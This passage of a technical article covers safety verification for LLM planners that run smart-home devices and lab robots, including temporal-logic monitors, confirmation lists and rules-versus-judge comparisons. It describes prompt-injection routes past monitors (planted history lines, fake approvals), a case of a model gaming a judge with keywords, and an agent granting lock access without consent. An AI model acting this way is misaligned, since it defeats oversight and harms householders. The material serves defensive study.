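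Users can then correct the mistake in ordinary words. When Hewitt added the sentence "arming relates to security", the model turned on the camera and locked both doors. She gives several examples in which one short correction was enough, though she picked the examples and wrote the corrections herself. Masood and colleagues also store the user's phrase with the intended device, so users don't have to make the same correction twice.

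Correcting an action afterwards is fine for a lamp or an alarm clock. It is too late for a front door that has stood unlocked for an hour because nobody was listening, so some functions need confirmation beforehand. The rule file can list them:

```yaml
entrance:
  smart_lock:
    lock: { confirm: after_outside_text }
    unlock: { confirm: always }
kitchen:
  oven:
    turn_on: { confirm: always }
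    turn_off: { confirm: after_outside_text }
    set_temperature: { confirm: always }
```

Unlocking and heating always need the user's confirmation, as do motorised windows, garage doors and boilers. Other functions need it only if the planner has read outside text.

A fixed list is safer for these functions than letting the model decide when to ask. Jin and colleagues tested that decision on SAGE's set of 50 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. DS-IA completed 71.43% of the clear tasks without an unnecessary question, compared with 42.86% for SAGE. But both systems asked a question in only 75% of the tasks that needed one, which is too few when the request concerns a lock. Letting the model decide makes more sense when the ambiguity is harmless. In an example from the *SMH-Bench* prompt, a user remarks that the living room is a little hot, and the assistant asks whether to adjust the fan or the air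 conditioner.

The code should also handle the answer. If the reply goes through the planner, a planner that has read an attacker's text could report a yes that nobody gave. The verifier should instead hold the step, ask "Unlock the front door?" and wait for a tap on the user's phone or a spoken yes that the speech recogniser passes to it directly. A tap is safer because the recogniser can also pick up a yes from a television. The approval should cover only that step with those values and expire after perhaps half a minute. Once the user approves, the verifier has to repeat its state checks.

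Confirmation fails if people say yes without listening, and they are more likely to do so the more often the system asks. In the example home, the list above would make the system ask only before it unlocks the door or heats the oven, or after the assistant has read something from outside. If it also asked about every lamp, the household would probably start approving the oven without thinking.

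## Checking the order and combined effect of steps

Confirmation works for single functions that are plainly risky, such as unlocking a door. It is less useful when every step looks harmless and the danger comes from the combination. Suppose a planner controls a laboratory robot and writes two steps:

1. transfer 50 ml of hydrochloric acid from bottle A to the beaker
2. transfer 50 ml of sodium hypochlorite solution from bottle B to the beaker

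The bottles and the beaker exist, the robot can transfer liquids, and 50 ml is within its limits, so each step passes its checks. But the mixed liquids release chlorine, a poisonous gas. The same accident happens in homes when someone mixes bleach, which contains sodium hypochlorite, with an acidic cleaner.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. One such rule, for hydrochloric acid, is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A check of a single step can't enforce this, because transferring one chemical into a container is dangerous only if an earlier step has already put the other there. Enforcing it requires a *temporal rule*, which restricts the order or combination of steps over time.

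### The rule in words and symbols

In words, no step may add hypochlorite to a vessel that has already received hydrochloric acid. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time, and in that notation the rule is

□ ∀*v* (add(NaClO, *v*) → ¬◆ add(HCl, *v*))

NaClO and HCl are the chemical formulas of the two substances, and add(*x*, *v*) means that the current step adds substance *x* to vessel *v*. The other symbols mean:

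- □: at every step
- ∀*v*: for every vessel *v*
- →: if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well
- ¬: not
- ◆: now or at some earlier step

A second rule with the chemicals swapped covers the opposite order.

A *monitor* is a program that reads the steps one by one and reports the first one that breaks a rule. For this rule it doesn't have to store the whole history, only which of the two chemicals each vessel has received. Here is a monitor working through a slightly longer plan:

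| Step | What the target vessel has received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| transfer acid to the beaker | nothing | pass |
| transfer hypochlorite to the flask | nothing | pass |
| stir the beaker | – | pass, because the step adds nothing |
| transfer hypochlorite to the beaker | acid | block |

The formula has a practical flaw. Because ◆ reaches back without limit, the beaker can never hold hypochlorite again, even after a thorough wash. The symbol S, for "since", fixes this:

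□ ∀*v* (add(NaClO, *v*) → ¬(¬wash(*v*) S add(HCl, *v*)))

The part in the outer brackets after the arrow is true if the vessel has received acid and no step has washed it since.

A step may also not name the chemical. "Transfer 50 ml from the flask to the beaker" is just as dangerous as the blocked step, but the monitor can detect this only if it has a record of what the flask contains. LabGuard tracks the contents directly, without temporal logic. It stores the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of each container, and blocks a transfer if the destination already holds something incompatible. This enforces the same rule, because the contents reflect the earlier transfers. A stored state is usually easier to work with, but temporal logic is more useful for facts that the state doesn't record, such as whether somebody gave permission an hour ago.

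LabGuard checks pairs of chemicals against a table of incompatible ones and treats every unlisted pair as compatible. A laboratory would be safer if the robot could mix only pairs that someone has approved.

### Earlier steps change the state

Jin and colleagues' cascade checks every step against the same snapshot, in which the beaker is empty, so both transfers would pass even if the cascade had LabGuard's rule. If the beaker contained acid at the start, the cascade would also reject a safe plan that washes the beaker before adding hypochlorite.

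The remedy is to track each action's effects, as STRIPS did. The verifier makes a scratch copy of the state, and each time a step passes, it applies that step's effects to the copy before testing the next one:

```python
def check_plan(plan, contents, incompatible):
    contents = {vessel: set(held) for vessel, held in contents.items()}
    for number, step in enumerate(plan, start=1):
        if step.function == "wash":
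            contents[step.vessel].clear()
        elif step.function == "transfer":
            moved, target = contents[step.source], contents[step.target]
            for a in moved:
                for b in target:
                    if frozenset((a, b)) in incompatible:
                        return f"step {number} would mix {a} and {b}"
            target |= moved
    return "pass"
```

For the two transfers, this returns "step 2 would mix NaClO and HCl". It also handles the unnamed liquid in the flask, because it looks up what the source contains.

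*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to agents that help plan military operations. In its main example, an agent requests protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable alone, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a flight with that marking may not carry. The system tries each call on a copy of the world and carries it out only if no rule is broken. In simulation, a planner that hadn't been given the rules broke them in most missions without this check and in none with it. About four in five of the missions in which the system refused a call still reached an acceptable outcome.

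They also warn that when one call changes several facts at once, the monitor has to record them all under one time. It is easy to write code that records them one after another as separate moments, which makes any rule with a time limit slightly wrong without raising an error.

The scratch copy contains predictions, and a step that passes can still fail when it runs. If a pump jams while washing the beaker, the copy will show the beaker as clean when it is actually still full of acid. So even after checking the whole plan on the copy, the verifier must still check the actual state just before each step.

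The short function above is enough for most household requests, which produce a plain list of steps, but plans with branches and loops need more. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks plans that a software agent writes as small Python programs. It converts each program into a diagram of states and transitions, then runs a *model checker*, a program that explores every path through the diagram to find one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan before any step runs. The checker can also reject a safe plan, because the diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times, including numbers that could never occur.

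### When the verifier rejects one step of several

Suppose the laboratory has a gas burner and an extractor fan, and the planner writes this plan:

1. turn on the extraction fan
2. light the burner
3. hold the beaker over the flame for five minutes
4. turn off the burner

Suppose a plan's first step turns on the "extraction fan" and a later step lights a burner. The record has an "extractor fan" but no "extraction fan", so the first step fails the device check. Jin and colleagues' algorithm replaces that step with an error token and runs the others. The burner then lights without ventilation, even though each step that ran was valid.

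A state rule can prevent this if someone has written one. If a rule lets the burner light only while the fan is on, rejecting the fan step leaves the fan off in the scratch copy, so the burner step fails too. But no one can write a rule for every link between steps. If someone asks the assistant to close the bedroom window and then run the dehumidifier, running the dehumidifier is pointless if the window stays open, but a household is unlikely to have a rule about that.

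For such cases, the plan itself can declare which steps depend on which:

```yaml
- { id: fan,   do: extraction_fan.turn_on }
- { id: flame, do: burner.light,          needs: [fan] }
- { id: heat,  do: robot.hold_over_flame, needs: [flame] }
- { id: off,   do: burner.turn_off }
```

```python
def run_plan(plan, check, send):
    done, report = set(), {}
    for step in plan:
        unmet = [name for name in step.needs if name not in done]
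        if unmet:
            report[step.id] = f"skipped because '{unmet[0]}' did not run"
            continue
        verdict = check(step)
        if verdict == "pass" and not send(step):
            verdict = "device did not confirm"
        if verdict == "pass":
            done.add(step.id)
        report[step.id] = verdict
    return report
```

When the check rejects the fan, the code skips the flame, and because the flame didn't run, it skips the heating too. The `send` function should return true only once the device has confirmed the change, so that a broken fan motor stops the later steps just as a wrong fan name does. Each step therefore has to wait for the steps it depends on. Sending all the commands in parallel, as Home Assistant does when a command covers several devices, would light the burner before the fan was confirmed to be running.

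The last step, turning off the burner, deliberately has no dependencies, because steps that make things safe should run whatever happened before them. If it depended on the heating step, a failure there would leave the flame burning. Stopping the whole plan at the first failure would also leave it burning.

Sometimes a step makes sense only if a later one will work. Suppose someone asks to unlock the front door for a delivery and then point the hall camera at the door. If the home has no hall camera, the door should probably stay locked, but the code above would unlock it. A builder can let the plan mark such steps as a group, check the whole group on the scratch copy first, and run none of them if any step fails.

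The planner writes these declarations and can omit one, so links that matter for safety, such as the one between the fan and the burner, also belong in the rule file. If the planner declares no links for a step, it is reasonable to treat the step as independent in a home, where a request is often a list of unrelated wishes. In a laboratory procedure, it is safer to assume that every step, except those that turn things off, needs all the earlier ones.

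### Rules that people write in advance

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, leave the rules to people and the enforcement to logic. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for temporal rules. In that language, the rule about the fan could be:

`Before(light(burner = b), True, turn_on(device = d), d == "extractor_fan")`

The first part is the call the rule restricts. The second is a condition for when the rule applies, and "True" means always. The third is a call that must have come earlier, and the fourth is a condition on that call. An `After` rule instead requires a later call, such as closing every file the agent has opened. Rules can also query the current state, which is necessary for the fan because the `Before` rule would still hold if the agent had turned the fan on and then off again.

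The system checks each call as soon as the language model finishes writing it. It adds the call to the list of earlier calls, translates the list and the rules into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. If the formula can't be true, the system discards the call. With an open model, whose word probabilities it can read, the system goes back to the start of the call and lets the model choose again from there. With a commercial model, it has to request a new call from scratch. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error. The rules, the translation into logic and the solver are deterministic, and only the model that proposes the calls is learned.

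Kamath and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with no physical devices. *Conformance* here is how well the agent kept to the rules for using its tools, and *utility* is the share of tasks that it completed without breaking them:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With it | Utility without Agent-C | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
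| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Like DCP's perfect score on the reboot calls, the 100% mostly confirms that the software works. The gain in utility is more informative, because one might expect blocking to reduce the number of completed tasks. The gain makes sense for rules like "identify the customer first", where the model can comply by adding the missing step and continuing. In a home, the easiest way to comply may be to use a different device, which brings back the risk of forced grounding.

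Even a person can mistranslate a rule. The shop's policy is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In Agent-C's version, the payment method must match the original or its identifier must contain the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the rule doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The shop's own software may do so.

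### Rules that a model translates from written text

A laboratory may have hundreds of pages of safety instructions, and turning them into code by hand is slow. LabGuard uses a language model for this. The model is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training, and it converts each written rule into a form with six fields. For the rule about acid and hypochlorite, they are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
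| Type of rule | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO |
| Actions it applies to | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

Ordinary code then checks that the form is complete and that the substances are in the laboratory's register, and selects a matching check from a library. No language model runs while the robot works, so a person can read and correct the translated rules in advance, which is the main advantage of this design. But the code rejects any form it can't use, and nothing then enforces that rule, so somebody has to go through the rejected forms.

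Yang and colleagues trained and tested the translator on 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, reference works and their own experts, which they reworded to make 812 examples. They then ran the resulting checks on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe and 30 safe:

| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns written by hand | 34 of 70 | 9 |
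| LabGuard's translator | 41 of 70 | 7 |
| Correct forms made by people | 54 of 70 | 4 |

Translation caused 13 missed hazards and three extra false alarms, based on a comparison of the last two rows. The verifier missed the other 16 hazards even with the correct forms, because the library has no check for them. One of these is a reaction that gives off heat. Someone would have to program new checks to catch such hazards, since a better translator wouldn't help.

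The translator does worse on rules from a type of source it hasn't seen in training. On such rules, it got the condition exactly right in only 23.1% of cases, although this strict score counts "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applies to, scoring 79.4 out of 100.

The main result is a drop in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from guarded robots, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adding a guard. The 39.5% rate occurred when Qwen3-8B translated the rules without extra training. Using simple text patterns instead gave a lower rate, 34.2%.

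Yang and colleagues also connected the checks to a simulated robot arm. The checks changed the robot's behaviour in fewer than 0.5% of its control steps and didn't lower its success on any of the 14 tasks. In a harder pouring test designed to provoke accidents, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. Most of the reduction came from a filter that limits how the arm moves, which alone lowered violations to 0.9 per run, so the arm tests provide little evidence about the chemical rules. The whole evaluation took place in simulation.

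A translation can also be valid logic and still lose the point of the instruction. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model translates household tasks into temporal logic. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the example formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

where F means "at some later point" and ∧ means "and". All three things have to happen, but the formula doesn't mention their order, so a robot could serve first and heat the water afterwards. A software library checks the formula, but only for correct syntax, and this formula passes. The formula doesn't decide anything in VerifyLLM anyway. Its terms go into a prompt, and a language model reads the plan a few steps at a time and chooses whether to move, remove or add a step. In spite of the logic, the verdict is a learned judgement.

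One way to catch such errors is to test each translated rule on a few short plans that a person has labeled as pass or fail. A plan that serves the tea first should fail, but the formula above would accept it.

### Rules that a model writes during the task

*RoboSafe* (2025) gives the model even more to do. The system guards household robots, and its rules come from a vision-language model, a model that takes images as well as text. When a task starts, the model reads the instruction and writes temporal rules of three kinds:

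- A *prerequisite* requires an earlier action, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on.
- An *obligation* requires a later action within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off again.
- An *adjacency* rule requires an action immediately after another.

Ordinary Python code then compares these rules with the robot's recent actions. If the actions break a rule, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan and lets the robot continue. A separate check handles dangers in the current scene. Before each action, the model describes what the camera shows, retrieves similar cases from a memory, and writes conditions that the code evaluates. If any condition indicates a danger, the guard blocks the action.

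Python evaluates a given rule deterministically, but the model may write a different rule for the same task another time, or miss the danger. The guard also stores new conditions in its memory for reuse if they run without an error. This check excludes broken code, but a wrong condition can still pass it.

The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulated household with three agents based on GPT-4o, an older model. These are averages over the three:

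| Measure | Without a guard | With RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous single instructions carried out | 84.11% | 4.78% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.00% | 36.67% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan that was also carried out | 8.00% | 32.00% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96.22% | 89.00% |

The guard was far better at blocking a dangerous action than at getting the order of a long task right. Nearly two thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan with the guard. The test also seems to have been small, since every percentage for a single agent is an even number, which would fit a set of 50 tasks. Fixed rules written in advance produced safe plans for 9.33% of these tasks, no better than having no guard. That result depends heavily on whether the rules covered the dangers in the test.

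*RoboSafe* also reports that the guard adds only 0.02 seconds per action. This figure probably leaves out the calls to the vision-language model, which normally take much longer.

Obligations are the most useful idea here for a home, because a verifier that only blocks steps can't enforce them. If a plan turns on the oven and never turns it off, no individual step is wrong. Agent-C's solver checks for missing required calls at the end of a session. RoboSafe counts steps, which doesn't suit an oven, because the count stops if the robot turns the oven on and then stands still. A home verifier should use a clock. If the household wants the oven off after two hours, the verifier starts a timer when the oven goes on, and when it runs out, the verifier turns the oven off or alerts someone. This requires the verifier to act by itself, so a person should approve a short list of the actions it may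 take.

### What the log has to contain

A temporal rule can only use events that somebody recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much difference this makes. They replayed recorded runs of software agents through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, without running any language model. The runs came mainly from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection in banking, travel and office work, and STAC, which contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

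They wrote five general rules, and each requires approval before a risky kind of action. The rule for deletion, for example, is

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

The other four cover switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and operating or configuring devices. Code classified each call by kind of action, looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name.

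| Collection | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (runs by GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |

Checking the order of steps contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only six of the STAC attacks did. Without an approval, "no deletion without approval" becomes "no deletion", and a simple list of forbidden words gives the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues point out. They also couldn't test rules such as "within the last hour", because neither collection had timestamps or a record of state changes.

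AgentDojo's design makes approvals impossible, because the user sends only one message, at the start. To check whether this is typical, the researchers looked at τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks on which Agent-C was tested. Its users converse with the agent, and in 52.5% of 1,980 runs the user gave permission before the agent changed any data. Good results on AgentDojo or STAC are therefore poor evidence that temporal rules work, but the finding doesn't count against such rules in general.

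The rules improved when the recordings contained relevant information. One version flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier transactions. Compared with flagging every transfer, this cut alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but a larger comparison across many models showed the same trend.

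However, an attacker can write to the history that the rule relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an entry from the account's records, 94% of the flagged runs passed. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule still caught as many attacks as before. In a home, a calendar entry could similarly say "the owner has approved unlocking the door", so the monitor should count only approvals that came directly from the user.

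The rule also has to check what the user approved. In one recording from a third collection, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without asking the owner. The researchers' rule for this case requires earlier consent but doesn't specify what the consent must be for. If the owner had agreed to something else that morning, such as sharing a photo, the rule would have allowed the agent to give the dog walker permanent access.

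To test rules with time limits, Kekatos and colleagues had to write the logs themselves. One log tests a rule that a building's compressor may start only if a damper, a flap in an air duct, has opened within the past three hours. When the compressor started four hours after the damper opened, the monitor correctly reported a violation. It flagged all six violations in that log and none of the seven permitted actions. This shows that the logic can express such rules, but not how often they would matter in a real building.

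They propose twelve fields for every logged event, including the time, who acted, the object, the state before and after, an identifier for any approval, and the source of the information. A home hub usually already records the time, the device and its states. It is less likely to record who approved a step or which email a value came from, so the builder will probably have to add those.

The monitor also has to keep its history when the hub restarts. Without it, a rule that requires an earlier event, such as an approval, will refuse good steps until someone repeats the approval. A rule that forbids a step after an earlier event fails silently, because the monitor has no record of the acid in the beaker and allows the hypochlorite to be added.

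## Choosing between rules and a learned judge

Each rule in the previous sections exists because someone foresaw a problem. If nobody foresaw that the planner might respond to "I'm off to work" by setting the thermostat to 30 °C, the step passes, because 30 is within the thermostat's range. A learned judge could reject the step even if nobody had anticipated it.

The fullest comparisons of rules and learned judges come from other fields. *AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks software agents' commands, web requests and database queries before they run, using 170 rules and, optionally, a language model as a judge. A month later, in a second paper titled *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested newer judges and other ways of using them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of agents that place medical orders in a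 simulated hospital record, and compared how well rules and judges found them. Neither author tested household devices, so applying their results to a home is an inference.

### Where rules are stronger

A rule always gives the same verdict for the same input, but a learned judge may not, even at temperature zero. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five language models records of agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. Pairs of identical runs produced opposite verdicts 0.7% to 6.8% of the time. In Ghafouri's study, repeated verdicts agreed in 93.4% of cases.

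Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same as the old one. For three of the models, moving an exception clause to the front of the policy changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the differences between identical runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no such effect. The researchers chose many borderline cases, so everyday requests would probably produce fewer changes.

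A household policy might say "Nobody may unlock the door after 11 pm, except family members." Someone could rewrite it as "Family members may unlock the door at any time. Nobody else may do so after 11 pm." The meaning is the same, but a learned judge might treat a borderline request differently. The household would therefore have to test the judge again after every edit to the policy, even one that only changed the wording.

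The software around a judge can matter even more than the wording of its prompt. When Chenglin Yang used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge with a short prompt about the safety of actions, the model wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless actions. Inside NeMo Guardrails, a framework designed for chatbots, the same model wrongly flagged 96.2% of them.

Rules are also much faster. In the same tests, the rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 1.3 seconds over the internet. Adding a judge would noticeably slow a home assistant that already needs two to three seconds per command, especially if the judge examined each step separately. The judge also needs the home record in its prompt, which either costs money or uses computing power in the home. If the judge runs in the cloud, it is unavailable when the connection fails.

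When a rule rejects a step, the reason is the check that failed. A judge's reason is generated text, which can contradict its verdict. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which judges had passed a run that misreported a clinical value. In nine of them, the explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the patient's record but still described the run as safe. When a judge's explanation is right, though, it can be more helpful than a rule's. A household learns more from "This would heat an empty house all day" than from "value out of range".

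Persuasive writing can't sway rules that compare fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems in which one language model rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score from a judge. In one document-review task, the rewriting model detected that the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, and added an instruction to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

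The planner's explanation can have a similar effect on a judge. When Ghafouri showed the judges the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, they became worse at detecting misreported values. A judge that read the explanation from Hewitt's planner, "Enabled security measures to guard the home", might be less likely to notice that the plan left the garage unlocked. The judge should see the proposed step but not the planner's argument for it.

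When someone can state a limit exactly, a range check is a better choice than a learned judge. The clinical test included nine cases in which the agent ordered ten times the correct dose. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of them. The rules caught all nine, along with the nine cases in which the agent ordered a tenth of the correct dose.

Rules can also be more accurate overall when the actions resemble those the rules were written for. Chenglin Yang's rules gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions, while five judges scored between 76.2% and 91.0%. But the rules included fixes for actions in this set that earlier versions had got wrong, so the comparison favours the rules.

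### Where a judge is stronger

A judge's main advantage is that it can assess actions nobody anticipated. Chenglin Yang collected 189 new actions, and for about half of them the right verdict depended on intent. For example, an agent could use the same command and the same approved company storage to upload a finished program or to leak passwords.

In the table below, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, including a warning. A miss is a dangerous action that the checker allowed or only warned about.

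| Checker | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| 170 rules plus a new set for cloud software | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

The three strongest judges performed much better than the rules on every measure. Chenglin Yang wrote the extra rules after studying similar examples, and they made no difference in the database, system monitoring and software package categories. The paper concludes that rules cannot detect threats that depend on intent, however many rules there are.

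That conclusion is too strong. The extra rules raised accuracy by 12 and 13 percentage points in two other categories that the paper classes as dependent on intent. Its clearest example of such dependence is a command that reads a stored password. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief stealing the password might run exactly the same command. As the paper argues, nothing that looks only at the command can distinguish the two cases, so a learned judge that sees only the command can't either.

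The judge needs more information than the command alone. A verifier needs the user's request to tell a correct step for the study-room dehumidifier from a substitution. A rule can use the request too, as the room-name comparison does, but the judge can use a request like "guard the home" without someone first translating it into rooms and devices.

In Ghafouri's study, judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they were also given the agent's actions and the replies from the hospital record, they flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs and detected most of the errors. A judge for home devices should therefore receive the request, the step, the home record and any fresh readings from the devices.

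The 52.9% miss rate for rules probably doesn't apply to a home. AgentTrust's rules mostly describe dangerous patterns, so an action that matches none of them goes through. A cascade instead passes only what the home record and the rule file allow, so it refuses an unfamiliar device or function by default. But it still has difficulty recognising an allowed step that nobody wanted.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from household tasks. It used 100 recordings of people steering a simulated robot through tasks such as making a sandwich, with mistakes such as picking up a remote control while cooking or switching off a microwave that was never on. Four language models read each goal and list of actions and flagged mistakes. On a single reading, they found 68% to 80% of the mistakes, and 85%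 to 100% of their flags were correct. A rule-based baseline found 22% of the mistakes, and 71% of its flags were correct.

The headline figures, up to 90% of mistakes found and 100% of flags correct, come from different judges. DeepSeek-R1, the judge whose flags were all correct, found at most 68% of the mistakes. The judges also flagged some good actions, such as picking up a plate twice while setting the table. They were used to clean up recordings for training data, not to guard a device, and many of the mistakes were wasteful rather than dangerous. Still, a lookup in the home record can't detect an irrelevant action.

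A judge also doesn't need a new rule for each new kind of problem. Chenglin Yang's program grew from 22 rules to 170. Its accuracy on Yang's own 300 test actions rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86, but was no higher with 170, at 97.0%. Even the full set did badly on the 189 new actions.

But a judge also needs maintenance. If its provider replaces the model, someone has to test the judge again. Improving its instructions can be slow. In Wahi's project, rewriting a judge's scoring guide four times did not improve its agreement with reference scores for code quality. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. In a home, much of the upkeep of a cascade is keeping the home record correct, and a judge needs a correct record too.

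### Errors that one catches and the other misses

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Rules with access to the full patient record checked every copy, and so did six language models. The table gives the share of errors that the rules caught and the share that a majority of the six models caught.

| Planted error | Number | Rules | Majority of judges |
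|---|---|---|---|
| Action for the wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
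| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority caught 97% of the errors. The rules missed 29% and the majority missed 13%. If those misses were independent, the pair would have caught about 96% (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). If the majority had missed only errors that the rules also missed, the pair would have caught 87%. The actual 97% is close to the independent case, so the two largely miss different errors.

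The table also shows that misreported values are the only kind of error that both the rules and the majority sometimes missed, so every error that both missed was of this kind. More judges would probably not help much, because their mistakes overlap. Combining all six judges improved only slightly on the best one. A stricter rule that compares each reported number with the record seems more promising.

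In a household, the error closest to ordering the wrong test or drug is using a real device that the user didn't ask for. In both cases, the item exists and the instruction is valid, but it doesn't match the task. The rules missed all 60 of these device errors, apparently because no rule compared the device with the task. The result for wrong units also depends on the choice of rules. A rule like the one for the oven, which requires the unit in every step, would catch many unit errors without a judge.

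The gain from combining rules with a judge comes with more false alarms. The judges flagged 6% of the correct runs on average, with rates from 1% to 14% depending on the model. The rules flagged none, but only because Ghafouri had selected runs that passed them. The rules' false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown, so the combination's rate is unknown too.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. If a home planner makes a serious mistake in one step out of a hundred, about three out of four objections from a similar judge would be wrong. Blocking the step after each of those objections would be annoying, but asking the user a short question would often be acceptable.

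### Ways to combine them

The simplest combination runs a step only if both the rules and the judge accept it. Let *m* be the share of bad steps that a checker misses and *f* the share of good steps that it stops, with *r* for rules and *j* for the judge. If their errors are independent, then together they have

misses = *m*ᵣ × *m*ⱼ

false rejections = *f*ᵣ + *f*ⱼ − *f*ᵣ × *f*ⱼ

So adding the judge to the rules sharply reduces misses, but the combined false-alarm rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates. Chenglin Yang tested this on the 300 actions by sending DeepSeek-V3 everything the rules hadn't blocked and using the stricter verdict. Misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% (from seven to one), while false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% (from three to twelve). The formula predicts 9.6% false alarms, given the judge's own rate of 7.5%.

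Whether that is a good trade depends on the device. Nine unnecessary questions are a fair price for avoiding six dangerous uses of an oven, but not for avoiding six wrong lamp colours. The builder can reduce the false rejections in other ways, but most of them let some bad steps back in:

| Arrangement | Effect on misses | Effect on false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees only steps that the rules can't decide | more than if it saw every step | fewer, because it has fewer chances to object |
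| The judge's objection counts only above a set confidence | more as the threshold rises | fewer as the threshold rises |
| The judge's objection leads to a question | more if users approve without thinking | fewer, but users have to answer |
| The judge can override a rule's refusal | more, because it will approve some bad steps | fewer when the rule was wrong |

In AgentTrust, the rules can return "warn" or "review" when they are inconclusive. In a pilot test, Chenglin Yang consulted the judge only in those cases and got about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms. On the 300 actions, that works out to roughly 1.7% misses and 4.3% false alarms.

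In the June paper, the judge can instead make a verdict stricter only if its reported confidence meets a threshold, and it can't make a verdict more lenient. On the 630 actions, adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9%, or from 21 dangerous actions to three. False alarms stayed at 2.1%.

Those figures are for the best of four judges, though the other three also reached at least 97.5% accuracy. This test used a newer model as the judge than the earlier test did, as well as a different threshold. The paper's single independent author set the thresholds by hand, and different models needed different ones. All the tests replayed stored actions, so they don't show how the system would perform in live use.

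A builder also has to check what a judge's confidence score measures. Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, but many gave a high number with the verdict "safe", apparently as their confidence in that verdict. A threshold on these numbers would count confident "safe" verdicts as objections.

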